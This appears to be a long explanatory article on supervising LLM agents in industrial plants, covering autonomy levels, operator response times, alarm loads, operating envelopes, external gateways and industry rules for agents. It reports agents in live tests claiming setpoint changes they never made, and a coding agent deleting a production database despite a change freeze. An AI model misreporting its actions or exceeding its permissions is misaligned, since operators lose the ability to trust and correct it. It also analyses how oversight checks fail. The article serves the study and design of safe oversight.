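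Permissions may also change with the time of day. Manditereza suggests that an optimising agent could adjust parameters during steady production but only monitor during start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade, when operators have direct control. The same agent would then move between Levels 3 and 1 several times a week. Van Schalkwyk similarly allows for changing conditions, using a framework from the analyst firm LNS Research based on whether conditions are safe and whether the agent has experience of them. If conditions are safe but unfamiliar, people should guide the agent. If they are unsafe, safety systems or people take over, however autonomous the company wants its agents to be.

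One response is to report a measurement next to the level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns agents for chemistry research, proposes the mandatory human-intervention rate

*R*ₕ = *N*(gate) / *N*(decision),

where *N*(decision) is the number of decisions that matter in a workflow and *N*(gate) is the number of compulsory human checkpoints. If the dryer agent makes 1,000 setpoint decisions in a week and must pass 20 of them to a person, *R*ₕ is 0.02. If an operator has to approve them all, it is 1. Two agents at the same nominal level could have very different rates, and the number would reveal it.

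The measure counts only checkpoints, so it does not capture supervision by a person on the loop. An agent under constant watch and an agent whose log someone reads once a week would both score 0 if neither had to wait for approval. To tell them apart, a plant would also need to record something else, such as the share of actions that a person saw in time to reverse.

### One label, several arrangements

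The loop labels are no more consistent than the numbers. In the Fortune commentary *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* (2025), Norbert Jung, who heads Bosch's manufacturing software business, Bosch Connected Industry, uses the heading "Human on the loop, by design" for agents that give advice. These agents present options, show their logic and defer when their confidence is low. Operators "remain in control, but better informed". If the operator chooses among the options, that is a human in the loop. The heading would better suit the commentary's scheduling agent, which acts without waiting.

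*Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a legal review of the EU's AI Act, similarly uses "human-on-the-loop" to mean oversight that guarantees decisions are AI-assisted rather than AI-driven. On the plant floor, the phrase normally implies that decisions are AI-driven.

Other papers use "on the loop" for an agent that does act, but disagree about what the person does. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which is about software development, the person monitors by alert or dashboard and intervenes only on exceptions. Alerts and dashboards are different arrangements, since a person who waits for alerts is no longer watching individual actions. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about software security, the person "on the loop" defines an envelope in advance, can veto actions in real time, and audits a sample of them later. This job combines the roles of a human on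 the loop and a human above it. Ghanem argues that most disputes about human oversight come down to whether people mean approving each action or supervising an envelope.

The meaning of "in the loop" varies just as much. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems with this label have an *AI* in the loop, since people make the decisions and the software supplies information. It reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. Under this definition, an operator who has the final say on every setpoint would not be a human in the loop, though HiveMQ, ExxonMobil and most plant engineers would probably call that the clearest case.

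The highest levels of autonomy, called "out of the loop" or "full autonomy", may still leave people with considerable power. The vacuum cleaner's owner can set it up, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* includes a level called "full autonomy under constraints" at which a person can override the agent. Ghanem's "full autonomy" is stricter, with people hearing about actions afterwards or not at all.

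Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes what can happen when a manufacturer adopts a label and does nothing more. An AI system works through production plans and supplier problems overnight, and by morning a long queue of recommendations is waiting because every one needs approval. The company can truthfully say that people are in control, but it has never decided which decisions need a person. The dryer agent's operating envelope specifies those decisions without using a level or a label.

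## Can a supervisor on the loop step in before harm is done?

A supervisor on the loop can step in before harm is done if the process is slow, the agent acts rarely and the supervisor still knows the plant well. If any of these conditions fails, the correction is likely to come late or not at all. The agent's changes take effect at once in this mode, so the supervisor has only as long as the process takes to cause harm.

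### What the operator needs

To prevent harm, the operator has to notice the agent's action, understand that it is wrong, and have the authority, the means and enough time to stop it. Process engineers apply a similar test to alarms. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an alarm counts towards reducing the risk of a major accident only if the whole chain is in place: a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator's response, and the valve or other equipment through which the operator acts.

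At the dryer, a notice on the screen is one link in such a chain. The operator may put the setpoint back to 70 °C, but the agent is still trying to make the product drier and may raise it again ten minutes later. Joo and Kim's software checks for recent human changes before it writes to their test plant, but a buyer can't assume every product does. Somebody also has to be free to respond. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, warns that nobody may be free if the site is unstaffed for part of the day or the operator is busy unloading a tanker.

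A supervisor who has the authority to stop an agent may still not use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent not be overseen by anyone who benefits when its output goes through, because that person has a reason not to intervene. A shift supervisor with a production bonus has this conflict of interest whenever stopping the agent means stopping the line.

### The time condition

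The operator succeeds only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(intervene) + *t*(respond) < *T*(margin).

Here *T*(margin) is the time from the agent's bad action to when the process would reach a dangerous limit if nobody acted. The last term on the left, *t*(respond), is the time the process takes to reverse direction after the operator corrects it.

Suppose the dryer agent enters a setpoint that will bring the air to a dangerous temperature in eight minutes. The operator notices after one minute, takes four minutes to work out what is wrong, and takes one more to enter the correction. The steam coil is still hot and keeps heating the air for another three minutes. These illustrative times add up to nine minutes, so the air reaches a dangerous temperature even though the operator made no mistake.

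Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the same constraint for power grids, where operators work to a "Last Time To Decide", the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The deadline may be the moment when an overloaded line has heated and expanded so much that it disconnects automatically. At the dryer, the correction needs four minutes (one to enter and three to work), so the last time to decide is minute four, but the operator reaches a decision at minute five, which is a minute too late.

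Process engineers have long calculated a related quantity, the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

PST = (*PV*(hazard) − *PV*(alarm)) / (rate of change),

where *PV* is the measured variable, such as a temperature. If an alarm sounds at 80 °C, the equipment's limit is 120 °C and the temperature climbs by 4 °C a minute, the operator has ten minutes.

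Akintoye and Harrow then simulated three upsets around a distillation column. In one, a condenser lost its refrigerant and the gas leaving a compressor heated from 62 °C. In another, a valve at the top of the column closed and the pressure rose. In the third, the feed stopped and the liquid at the base drained away. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, recommended in 2007 that operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three upsets left them far less. The engineers concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety layer in any of these cases.

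The minimum operator response time varies between sources. The Petro Solutions gives 10 to 15 minutes as typical when the operator can act from the control room, and considerably longer when someone has to go out to the equipment. Even 10 minutes is longer than the dryer's eight-minute margin.

For supervision of an agent, the point from which response time is measured also matters. Akintoye and Harrow's formula counts from the alarm, but a bad setpoint begins to disturb the process before any alarm sounds, so an operator who waits for the alarm has already lost part of the margin. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the committee for IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, is retiring the term "process safety time" because practitioners have used it so inconsistently.

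### What a better display can change

A display can shorten detection by marking the agent's change the moment it happens, with the old value beside the new one. It can shorten diagnosis by showing the agent's reason and the readings behind it. A button that restores the previous setpoint saves some of the time needed to intervene, but it doesn't help if the operator must adjust a valve by hand. If these improvements cut the dryer operator's diagnosis from four minutes to two, the total falls to seven minutes and the correction arrives with a minute to spare.

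How quickly the process responds depends on how much heat is already in the coil and the air, so no display can speed it up. The margin also depends on the physical process, but limits set in advance on the size and speed of the agent's changes can lengthen it.

One spare minute is a small margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that automatic safety functions should respond in less than half of the process safety time. If the plant applied the same limit to the total response time at the dryer, the operator would have less than four minutes. Entering the correction and waiting for the air to respond take four minutes, so the operator would be too late even with instant detection and diagnosis.

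### What happens to people who only watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. Her paper is a short review that draws on other people's experiments, mostly about process plants and aircraft.

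Drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, among other studies, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The dryer's display may be livelier, with a change every ten minutes, but the operator is watching for a bad change, and there may be none for weeks. Bainbridge's answer was to give the monitoring to automatic alarms, but she then asked who would notice when the alarms failed. Making operators fill in a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

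Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to intervene suddenly doesn't get this preparation. The four minutes allowed for diagnosis at the dryer may therefore be too short for an operator who has spent the past hour on another unit.

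Operators' skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a year or two may perform like a novice again. After taking over, they also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. For example, if a dryer's steam valve slowly clogs, the PLC opens it further, and the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open.

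Bainbridge thought that an operator could not check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer weighed more factors, faster, than a person could. The operator could judge only whether the results looked acceptable. An LLM agent is a little easier to check because it can give its reasons in ordinary language and may act only a few times an hour. But a readable reason can still be wrong, and judging it takes knowledge of the plant, which fades with disuse.

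She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. That investment could reduce the labour savings a plant hopes for.

Vendors are more optimistic about the change. In *Even in autonomy, human insight remains* (Gibson, 2026), staff at the automation supplier Schneider Electric present operators as supervisors who have moved from constant vigilance to validating AI recommendations. Bainbridge's argument suggests that validation needs vigilance too. But the article gives a good example of what people add. An experienced field operator may notice an unusual vibration or slight corrosion before any sensor raises an alarm.

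*The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats people's variability as an asset without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) likewise defends the human response to alarms, because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Both points are reasons to keep people involved, but they favour someone who works with the process over someone who waits for it to fail.

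### Experiments with AI advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people deal with upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser and some without. The adviser combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. It recommended specific control values, and the participants decided what to do.

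The group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, followed the written procedure more closely, had fewer alarms and reported a lower task load. But it scored lower on overall performance and on situational awareness, which is the understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. The upsets ended about equally well in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser focused more on its suggestion than on the procedure.

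These results call for caution because they compare averages, the stated group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48 rather than 47, and the abstract claims that awareness increased. The experiment also treated the adviser's suggestions as optimal, so it shows how people perform with good advice but not whether they would catch bad advice, which is the supervisor's main job on the loop.

In the same research project, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested simpler help in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed 87 of them in four groups with increasing support. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Those whose system prioritised the alarms made fewer errors (*p* = 0.034) and prevented overheating for longer than those whose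 system displayed all alarms alike, though their control adjustments were less accurate. In the two scenarios without a flood, prioritising made little difference, but moving procedures from paper to the screen shortened response times in one of them.

Prioritising seems to help when there is too much to look at. The evidence for fewer errors is moderate, because that comparison involved 31 statistical tests and one or two would give p-values below 0.05 by chance. The students also lacked the long experience of real operators and did not face the same long periods of boredom.

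Neither experiment let an AI act by itself. The closest evidence on that comes from software development. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produced no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

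In this failure, the supervisor is alert but checks the wrong thing. At the dryer, an operator might confirm that the air has reached 74 °C, as the agent intended, and move on. The operator needed to check whether the moisture sensor was reading correctly when the agent chose that temperature. A plant that judges its supervisors by how many notices they open, or how confident they feel, could miss this failure.

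Human involvement can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports earlier studies in which computer-using agents did better when a person could review and steer them than when they worked entirely alone. Those people could shape the work as it progressed, and they weren't supervising a process that could reach a dangerous limit within minutes.

### How many actions one person can follow

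Control-room guidelines give a rough idea of how many alarms an operator can handle. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console. It rates about two as sub-optimal and anything above that as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading return to normal before dealing with the next one. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and a good system is in flood less than 1 per cent of the time.

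*Alarm Management by Numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, gives the guidelines' long-term maximum as 12 alarms an hour, which matches the two per ten minutes. It adds that the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them. These targets are informed rules of thumb for large plants with central control rooms. The sources behind them also change. The Safety Centre used the third edition of EEMUA 191, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth.

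A dryer agent that changes its setpoint every ten minutes produces six notices an hour. If each notice needed as much attention as an alarm, one such agent would fill the operator's target load and two would reach the maximum, before counting any real alarms. Most notices should need less attention, but if a proper check takes one minute, an operator with ten such agents has 60 minutes of checking to do every hour.

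One remedy is to stop showing routine changes as alarms, since an alarm is supposed to signal a problem that needs action. But a harmful change may look routine when the agent makes it. If the software announces only the changes it classifies as unusual, the operator has to notice the others by their effects, when some of the margin for preventing harm is already gone.

### Stopping an agent halfway

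An operator who spots a bad action in time may still cause harm by stopping the agent at the wrong moment. A task in Amazu and colleagues' simulator illustrates this risk, although a person does the work there. Nitrogen keeps up the pressure in a methanol tank while a pump draws methanol out. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump's power so that the pressure doesn't fall too far in the meantime. If the pressure does fall too far, the plant shuts down, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

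If an agent did this job and an operator halted it just after the switch, the pump would keep drawing methanol at full power while hardly any nitrogen came in. Stopping the agent would make the tank less safe, and the operator would have a few minutes to work out why.

The risk of stopping a machine also depends on the state of production. Manufacturing Today points out that a stop may do no harm during a planned changeover but be disastrous during a time-sensitive process. The industry group's manifesto in van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* warns that abrupt halts can leave equipment in an undefined or unsafe state. It requires immediate human override, safe shutdown and "graceful degradation", which means falling back to a simpler form of control.

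The safe fallback depends on the equipment. At the dryer, it may be enough to withdraw the agent's write access and restore the last setpoint an operator accepted, because the PLC keeps controlling the temperature. At the tank, the fallback has to finish the changeover or reverse it in the right order. The designer therefore has to mark the points in each sequence where the agent can stop safely and decide what the control system will do if someone presses the button between them.

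Bainbridge's advice on emergencies still applies. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can wait several minutes. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the process at all. The hardest cases are processes that someone has to stabilise because shutting them down is dangerous or very expensive. Manual responses may gain some time in those cases, but only if operators rehearse them often on a realistic simulator.

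Handing control to a person also takes time. Under ABB's target, for example, an operator should take over whenever the system requests it. If that operator needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the plant, the fallback has to hold the process steady for that long without help from the operator or the agent. During that time, the screen should show which steps the agent completed, which remain, what it changed and why it stopped. Separate software should keep this record, since the agent may have stopped because its language model is unavailable. The fallback stays in control until a named person has accepted the handover.

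### Approving everything

If a person must approve each action, the supervisor does not have to react before the process causes harm, and many organisations currently give their agents little autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 68 per cent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74 per cent rely mainly on human evaluation.

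The opposite complaint is that this creates a queue, like the overnight one that Manufacturing Today describes. Some recommendations will be out of date by morning, since a setpoint that suited the two o'clock batch may be wrong for the batch in the dryer by then. The person clearing the queue is also under pressure to get through it. After hundreds of sound recommendations, people may start accepting what the machine proposes without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias.

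*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve by habit, so the safest share of actions to send is less than 100%.

Showing a reviewer only the riskiest changes could stop more harmful ones than having them read every change, if the software that picks the list is accurate enough. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes in a shift, a few of them harmful. A reviewer who has to read all 200 gets tired and catches 30 per cent of the harmful ones, while a reviewer who sees only the 20 riskiest stays fresh and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones on that list. If the list includes 80 per cent of all the harmful changes, the reviewer stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of them, more than twice as many with a tenth of the reading. If it includes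 only a quarter, the reviewer stops about 23 per cent, and reading everything would be better. The two approaches break even when the list includes a third of the harmful changes.

An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 decisions.

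### Does moving to "on the loop" solve the problem?

Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop removes the approval queue, but the operator still can't check any more changes than before. Suppose a group of agents makes 60 changes an hour and the operator can properly check 20. If every change needs approval, the backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour shift, which hurts production and draws complaints. With the operator on the loop, those 320 changes take effect without a proper check, and the screen shows nothing unusual.

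Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop solves the problem when the only real drawback was waiting for approval. The dryer's small temperature changes could fit this case if they are few, the air responds slowly, the operator can reverse them, and the product can tolerate a few minutes at the wrong setting. An approval step there delays good changes and adds little protection. If the agent acts too fast or too often for the operator to keep up, the move hides the overload, and any remaining protection comes from automatic limits.

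The usual compromise is to manage by exception, as Will Dutton of the automation company UiPath suggests to Manufacturing Today, so that only actions above set thresholds go to a person. This can work well, but for actions below the thresholds, the plant relies on the judgment of the people who set them.

A plant can check whether operators review changes in time by recording the share of the agent's changes that an operator examined before the deadline for a decision. It can also test how well operators catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor misses. It also suggests rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue.

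Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Occasional tests that operators know about in advance may avoid this, though that is a guess. Planted errors are easier to use with a human in the loop, because the software can discard a false proposal even if the operator approves it. With a human on the loop, a planted change would reach the dryer, so the test has to run on a simulator or use a change too small to matter.

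## What does a human above the loop control?

A human above the loop controls the agent's goals, which equipment it may change, how far and how fast it may change it, and when it must ask for approval. They can also tighten or withdraw these terms. They don't control individual changes as they happen, and may not hear about them for days.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from five jobs that Sheridan gave the supervisor of an automated system: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Above the loop, the person keeps the planning, teaching and learning but gives up most of the monitoring and intervening. Baum and colleagues call this "anticipatory" oversight and note that other researchers call a similar role "human-over-the-loop". The division of work fits a dryer well, although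 the paper is philosophy and its main example is an agent that handles office correspondence.

### Choosing the objective

A human above the loop sets the agent's objective. For the dryer agent, "Keep moisture between 8 and 10 per cent and, within that band, use as little steam as possible" is a better objective than "Make the product drier" because it sets a limit on drying and puts the moisture target ahead of saving steam. Sharma (2026), in *Safe AI action in industrial operations*, an article from HiveMQ, assigns this job to the people who run the process and expects them to review the objective like any other operating standard. A World Economic Forum report, quoted by Business Standard, likewise leaves people to decide what the system should optimise for.

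Briefing an agent takes more care than briefing an employee. Baum and colleagues point out that employees learn a company's wider purposes through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An agent has no dependable equivalent, so somebody has to write those purposes down. Otherwise it may handle each moment well but fail to serve the wider purpose, like a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but hurries a passenger who cared most about arriving safely.

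The objective also has to be achievable within the limits. In one of Joo and Kim's live tests, the task was to warm a chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree on the air setpoint, and the safety software allowed a total setpoint change of 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. The agent could therefore succeed but probably not reach the 0.6 °C in its instructions. In one run it kept requesting changes after using up the allowance, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

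### The operating envelope as a rule

LNS Research's *Autonomous Operations* defines the safe operating envelope as the range of conditions in which a process can run without damage or failure. It advises companies to treat every state as unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. Before software can enforce an envelope, an engineer has to turn it into a test with a yes-or-no answer. If *r*′ is the setpoint the agent requests, the software allows the change only when all four of these conditions hold:

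| Condition | Rule | At the dryer |
|---|---|---|
| Range | *r*(min) ≤ *r*′ ≤ *r*(max) | 65 to 76 °C |
| Rate | *r*′ differs by no more than *d* from any setpoint in the last ten minutes | *d* = 2 °C |
| Plant state | The current state *s* is in the permitted set *S* | Steady production only |
| Predicted path | *T*(peak) + *ε* ≤ *T*(limit) | *T*(peak) + 3 ≤ 80 °C |

*T*(peak) is the highest air temperature that a model of the dryer predicts after the change, *ε* is the model's error, and *T*(limit) is the hard limit. If the product scorches above 80 °C and the model can be wrong by up to 3 °C, the predicted peak must not exceed 77 °C.

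The path condition blocks changes that the other conditions would allow. Say the dryer is at 74 °C in steady production and the agent requests 76 °C, which is within the range and the rate limit. A light load is about to enter and will take less heat out of the air than usual, so the model predicts that the air will overshoot to 78 °C before the PLC brings it back. The true peak could be 81 °C, so the software rejects the request. It would accept a request for 75 °C with a predicted peak of 76.5 °C.

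Whether the 3 °C margin is enough depends on what "an error of 3 °C" means. If it is the largest error the model can make, the margin is enough. If it is one standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, the air will exceed 80 °C about 16 per cent of the time when the predicted peak is 77 °C. If it is three standard deviations, the chance falls to about 0.13 per cent, but a week of 1,008 changes that all had a predicted peak of 77 °C would still produce one or two overshoots. Most changes will have a lower predicted peak, but an agent whose objective rewards hotter air will often run close to the limit, so the separate safety instrumented system is still needed.

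The software also has to measure the rate over a rolling ten minutes, because with fixed ten-minute periods the agent could add 2 °C at 9:59 and another 2 °C at 10:01. It has to treat a missing or out-of-date reading as a failed condition. The designer must also choose between refusing a bad request and correcting it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes control barrier functions, which replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. At the dryer, this might turn 76 °C into 75 °C. Production continues, but the software has to report the correction to the agent, which would otherwise base its next proposal on a dryer at 76 °C.

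### Permissions and escalation

The envelope limits how far the agent may move one setpoint, and the agent's permissions block access to anything it doesn't need. Manditereza recommends naming one person as the agent's owner and documenting which decisions the agent may make alone, which need approval and which it may never make. The dryer agent needs read access to the moisture data and the schedule, and write access to one setpoint. It should have no access to the fan, the PLC's gains or the file that holds its own envelope.

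A permission can also expire after a set number of uses. In Sharma's example, the software may correct a drifting temperature twice within a narrow band, and any further adjustment requires a person. The limit is useful when the corrections aren't working because the cause of the drift lies elsewhere.

Manditereza lists three situations in which an agent should escalate: it has met something unfamiliar, two objectives conflict, or the decision is above its authority. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the underlying choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting someone and the risk of acting alone. One way to write that balance is to ask a person when

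*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *q* the chance that the person would catch it, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the interruption. If a scorched batch costs £20,000, a routine change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scorching it and the person would catch half of such errors, asking saves £10 on average. That isn't worth a £15 interruption. For an unusual change with a 1 in 50 chance, asking saves £200.

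These probabilities are hard to estimate, and errors in either direction cause problems. The Institute for Supply Management's *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026) warns that operators who receive too many alerts start approving them without proper review. If the threshold is too loose, deviations build up unnoticed until they appear as scrap or downtime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decisions at defined points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

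Somebody also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. For anything consequential, Sharma says the safe choice is not to act. According to *Set Human Oversight*, a product manual from the same company, HiveMQ, a new agent acts without approval by default. If the owner turns approval on but leaves the timeout settings alone, the agent waits five minutes and then proceeds as if a person had approved. The manual recommends rejection on timeout for high-impact actions, but the owner has to set it. Otherwise, an engineer could easily believe that a person had approved an action when the request had only timed out.

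One held request doesn't have to stop all other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the held one and lets the rest continue. While a request for 78 °C waits, the dryer agent could still order a spare filter, but it couldn't commit to a schedule that depends on the higher temperature.

### Reviewing results and withdrawing authority

For each action, Sharma wants a record of what triggered it, which goal and boundary applied, what the system did, and whether a person approved or overrode it. This record has to come from the software that carries out the commands, because an agent's own summary can describe events that never happened. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five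 changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant.

At the dryer, the engineer would compare the log with the moisture results and look for repeated refusals at the same limit. These may mean the limit is too tight or the objective is pushing the agent against it. The engineer would also check how many hours the agent spent near a limit, even if it never crossed it.

Limits also go out of date as equipment ages and products change, so Sharma recommends regular reviews and a clear way to withdraw authority. Manufacturing Today argues that an agent's authority should shrink automatically when the data get worse or production conditions change. For example, whenever the moisture sensor misses a calibration, the dryer agent might lose write access and go back to making recommendations. Expanding its authority should take longer than reducing it and require evidence.

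### Why enforcement has to sit outside the agent

An agent's instructions are part of the text it reads, and nothing forces its output to comply with them. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live production database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor responded by changing the system around the agent. It separated development data from production data, improved recovery, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

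An agent may also exceed its permissions while reasoning sensibly. Joo and Kim's safety software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen targeted a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit on changes, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the fifteen concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not the limits, so agents that knew the limits would probably have had fewer commands refused. The software still enforced the limits without relying on the agents to know them, as external enforcement is meant to do.

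The usual design separates reasoning from actuation. The agent sends a request to a gateway, a small program that holds the only credentials for writing to the PLC. The gateway reads the plant's state itself, because the agent's account may be wrong, then writes the value if the four conditions hold. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a fallback for when the agent can't find an acceptable plan. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), designs in which the model's output drives the equipment directly have the weakest guarantees.

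The gateway's check should be deterministic, so the same plant state and request always produce the same verdict. Engineers can then test it on either side of each boundary, for example at 76.0 and 76.1 °C. They can't test a language model this way because its answer may change between attempts.

A second language model is a weaker check, particularly if it resembles the first. Ghanem gives a formula for software flaws that carries over. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes a harmful proposal in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that both happen, so that a harmful proposal gets through, is

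*P*(escape) = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both the agent and the checker. Suppose the agent errs in 2 per cent of situations and the checker misses 10 per cent of errors. If their failures are unrelated, 2 harmful proposals in 1,000 situations get through. Now suppose all the agent's errors fall in one difficult tenth of situations, where it errs 20 per cent of the time and the checker misses 55 per cent of errors. Elsewhere the checker misses 5 per cent. Both averages are unchanged, but 11 harmful proposals in 1,000 situations get through.

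An agent's confidence score is an even weaker safeguard. HiveMQ's software can require approval when the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. But the same reasoning step produces both the score and the analysis or plan, so a wrong answer with a high score goes through without approval. The threshold may be a reasonable way to sort requests, but it doesn't replace a limit.

Software outside the agent can also reduce the agent's authority when it behaves unusually. Manditereza calls this a circuit breaker, and gives the example of an agent that starts adjusting parameters far more often than before. If the dryer agent normally makes three changes an hour and suddenly makes twelve smaller ones, the breaker could restrict it to monitoring and alert its owner, even if every change is within the envelope.

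### The Digital Twin Consortium's ten laws

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, published ten laws for industrial agents in February 2026. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026), in *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto*, set out requirements and tests for each. Law 2, on physical models, and Law 6, on connections to plant systems, are mainly about engineering. The other eight bear on supervision:

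| Law | What it requires | What it gives the person above the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic validation and execution | The same state leads to the same validated action | Engineers can replay an incident |
| 3. Symbolic primacy | Explicit rules outrank the model's output | The written envelope prevails |
| 4. Separation of control | No direct path from agent to actuator | Every change passes a check |
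| 5. Emergency stop and override | People can always intervene, and control steps down to simpler modes | A safe way to withdraw authority |
| 7. Auditability | A record of what the agent did and why | Something to review |
| 8. Progressive autonomy | Autonomy matches human roles and the safety of the situation | Known decision rights at each level |
| 9. Multi-agent orchestration | Safety outranks optimisation when agents conflict | A rule for settling conflicts |
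| 10. Safe continuous learning | Learned changes need approval before use | The agent stays as approved |

The manifesto also says who must approve changes. A process engineer and an operations supervisor can approve a minor change to the rules. An increase in autonomy needs approval from the operations, safety and plant managers. No one who designed an agent may approve it for production use.

The manifesto divides conditions into green, yellow and red zones, but gives two accounts of human control in the yellow zone. One passage lets the agent act and notify a person, which puts the human on the loop, while another puts the human in the loop. The manifesto also proposes "supervisor agents" that review every decision in real time. If these use the same language model as the agents they supervise, they may make the same mistakes.

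The laws are a specification, not the result of a trial, and the document states that its opinions are the authors' own. Van Schalkwyk also has a commercial interest. The manifesto's site test requires at least 15 days of continuous autonomous operation, and *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto*, a page on the website of his company, XMPro, advertises "15+ days" of autonomous operation for XMPro's own product.

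Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley promise safety that is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". This claim is fair for the dryer's range limit if no other route to the PLC exists, but too strong for the path condition, which depends on a prediction. Neither condition helps if the readings are wrong.

### What can fail while the agent obeys every limit

A badly chosen objective can cause losses even if the automatic checks never refuse an action. Suppose the engineer asks for an average moisture of 9 per cent over the day. The agent could over-dry the morning's product, leave the afternoon's too wet and still meet the target exactly, while staying between 65 and 76 °C throughout. As Ghanem argues, automatic checks compare an action with a specification, but can't determine whether the specification is right.

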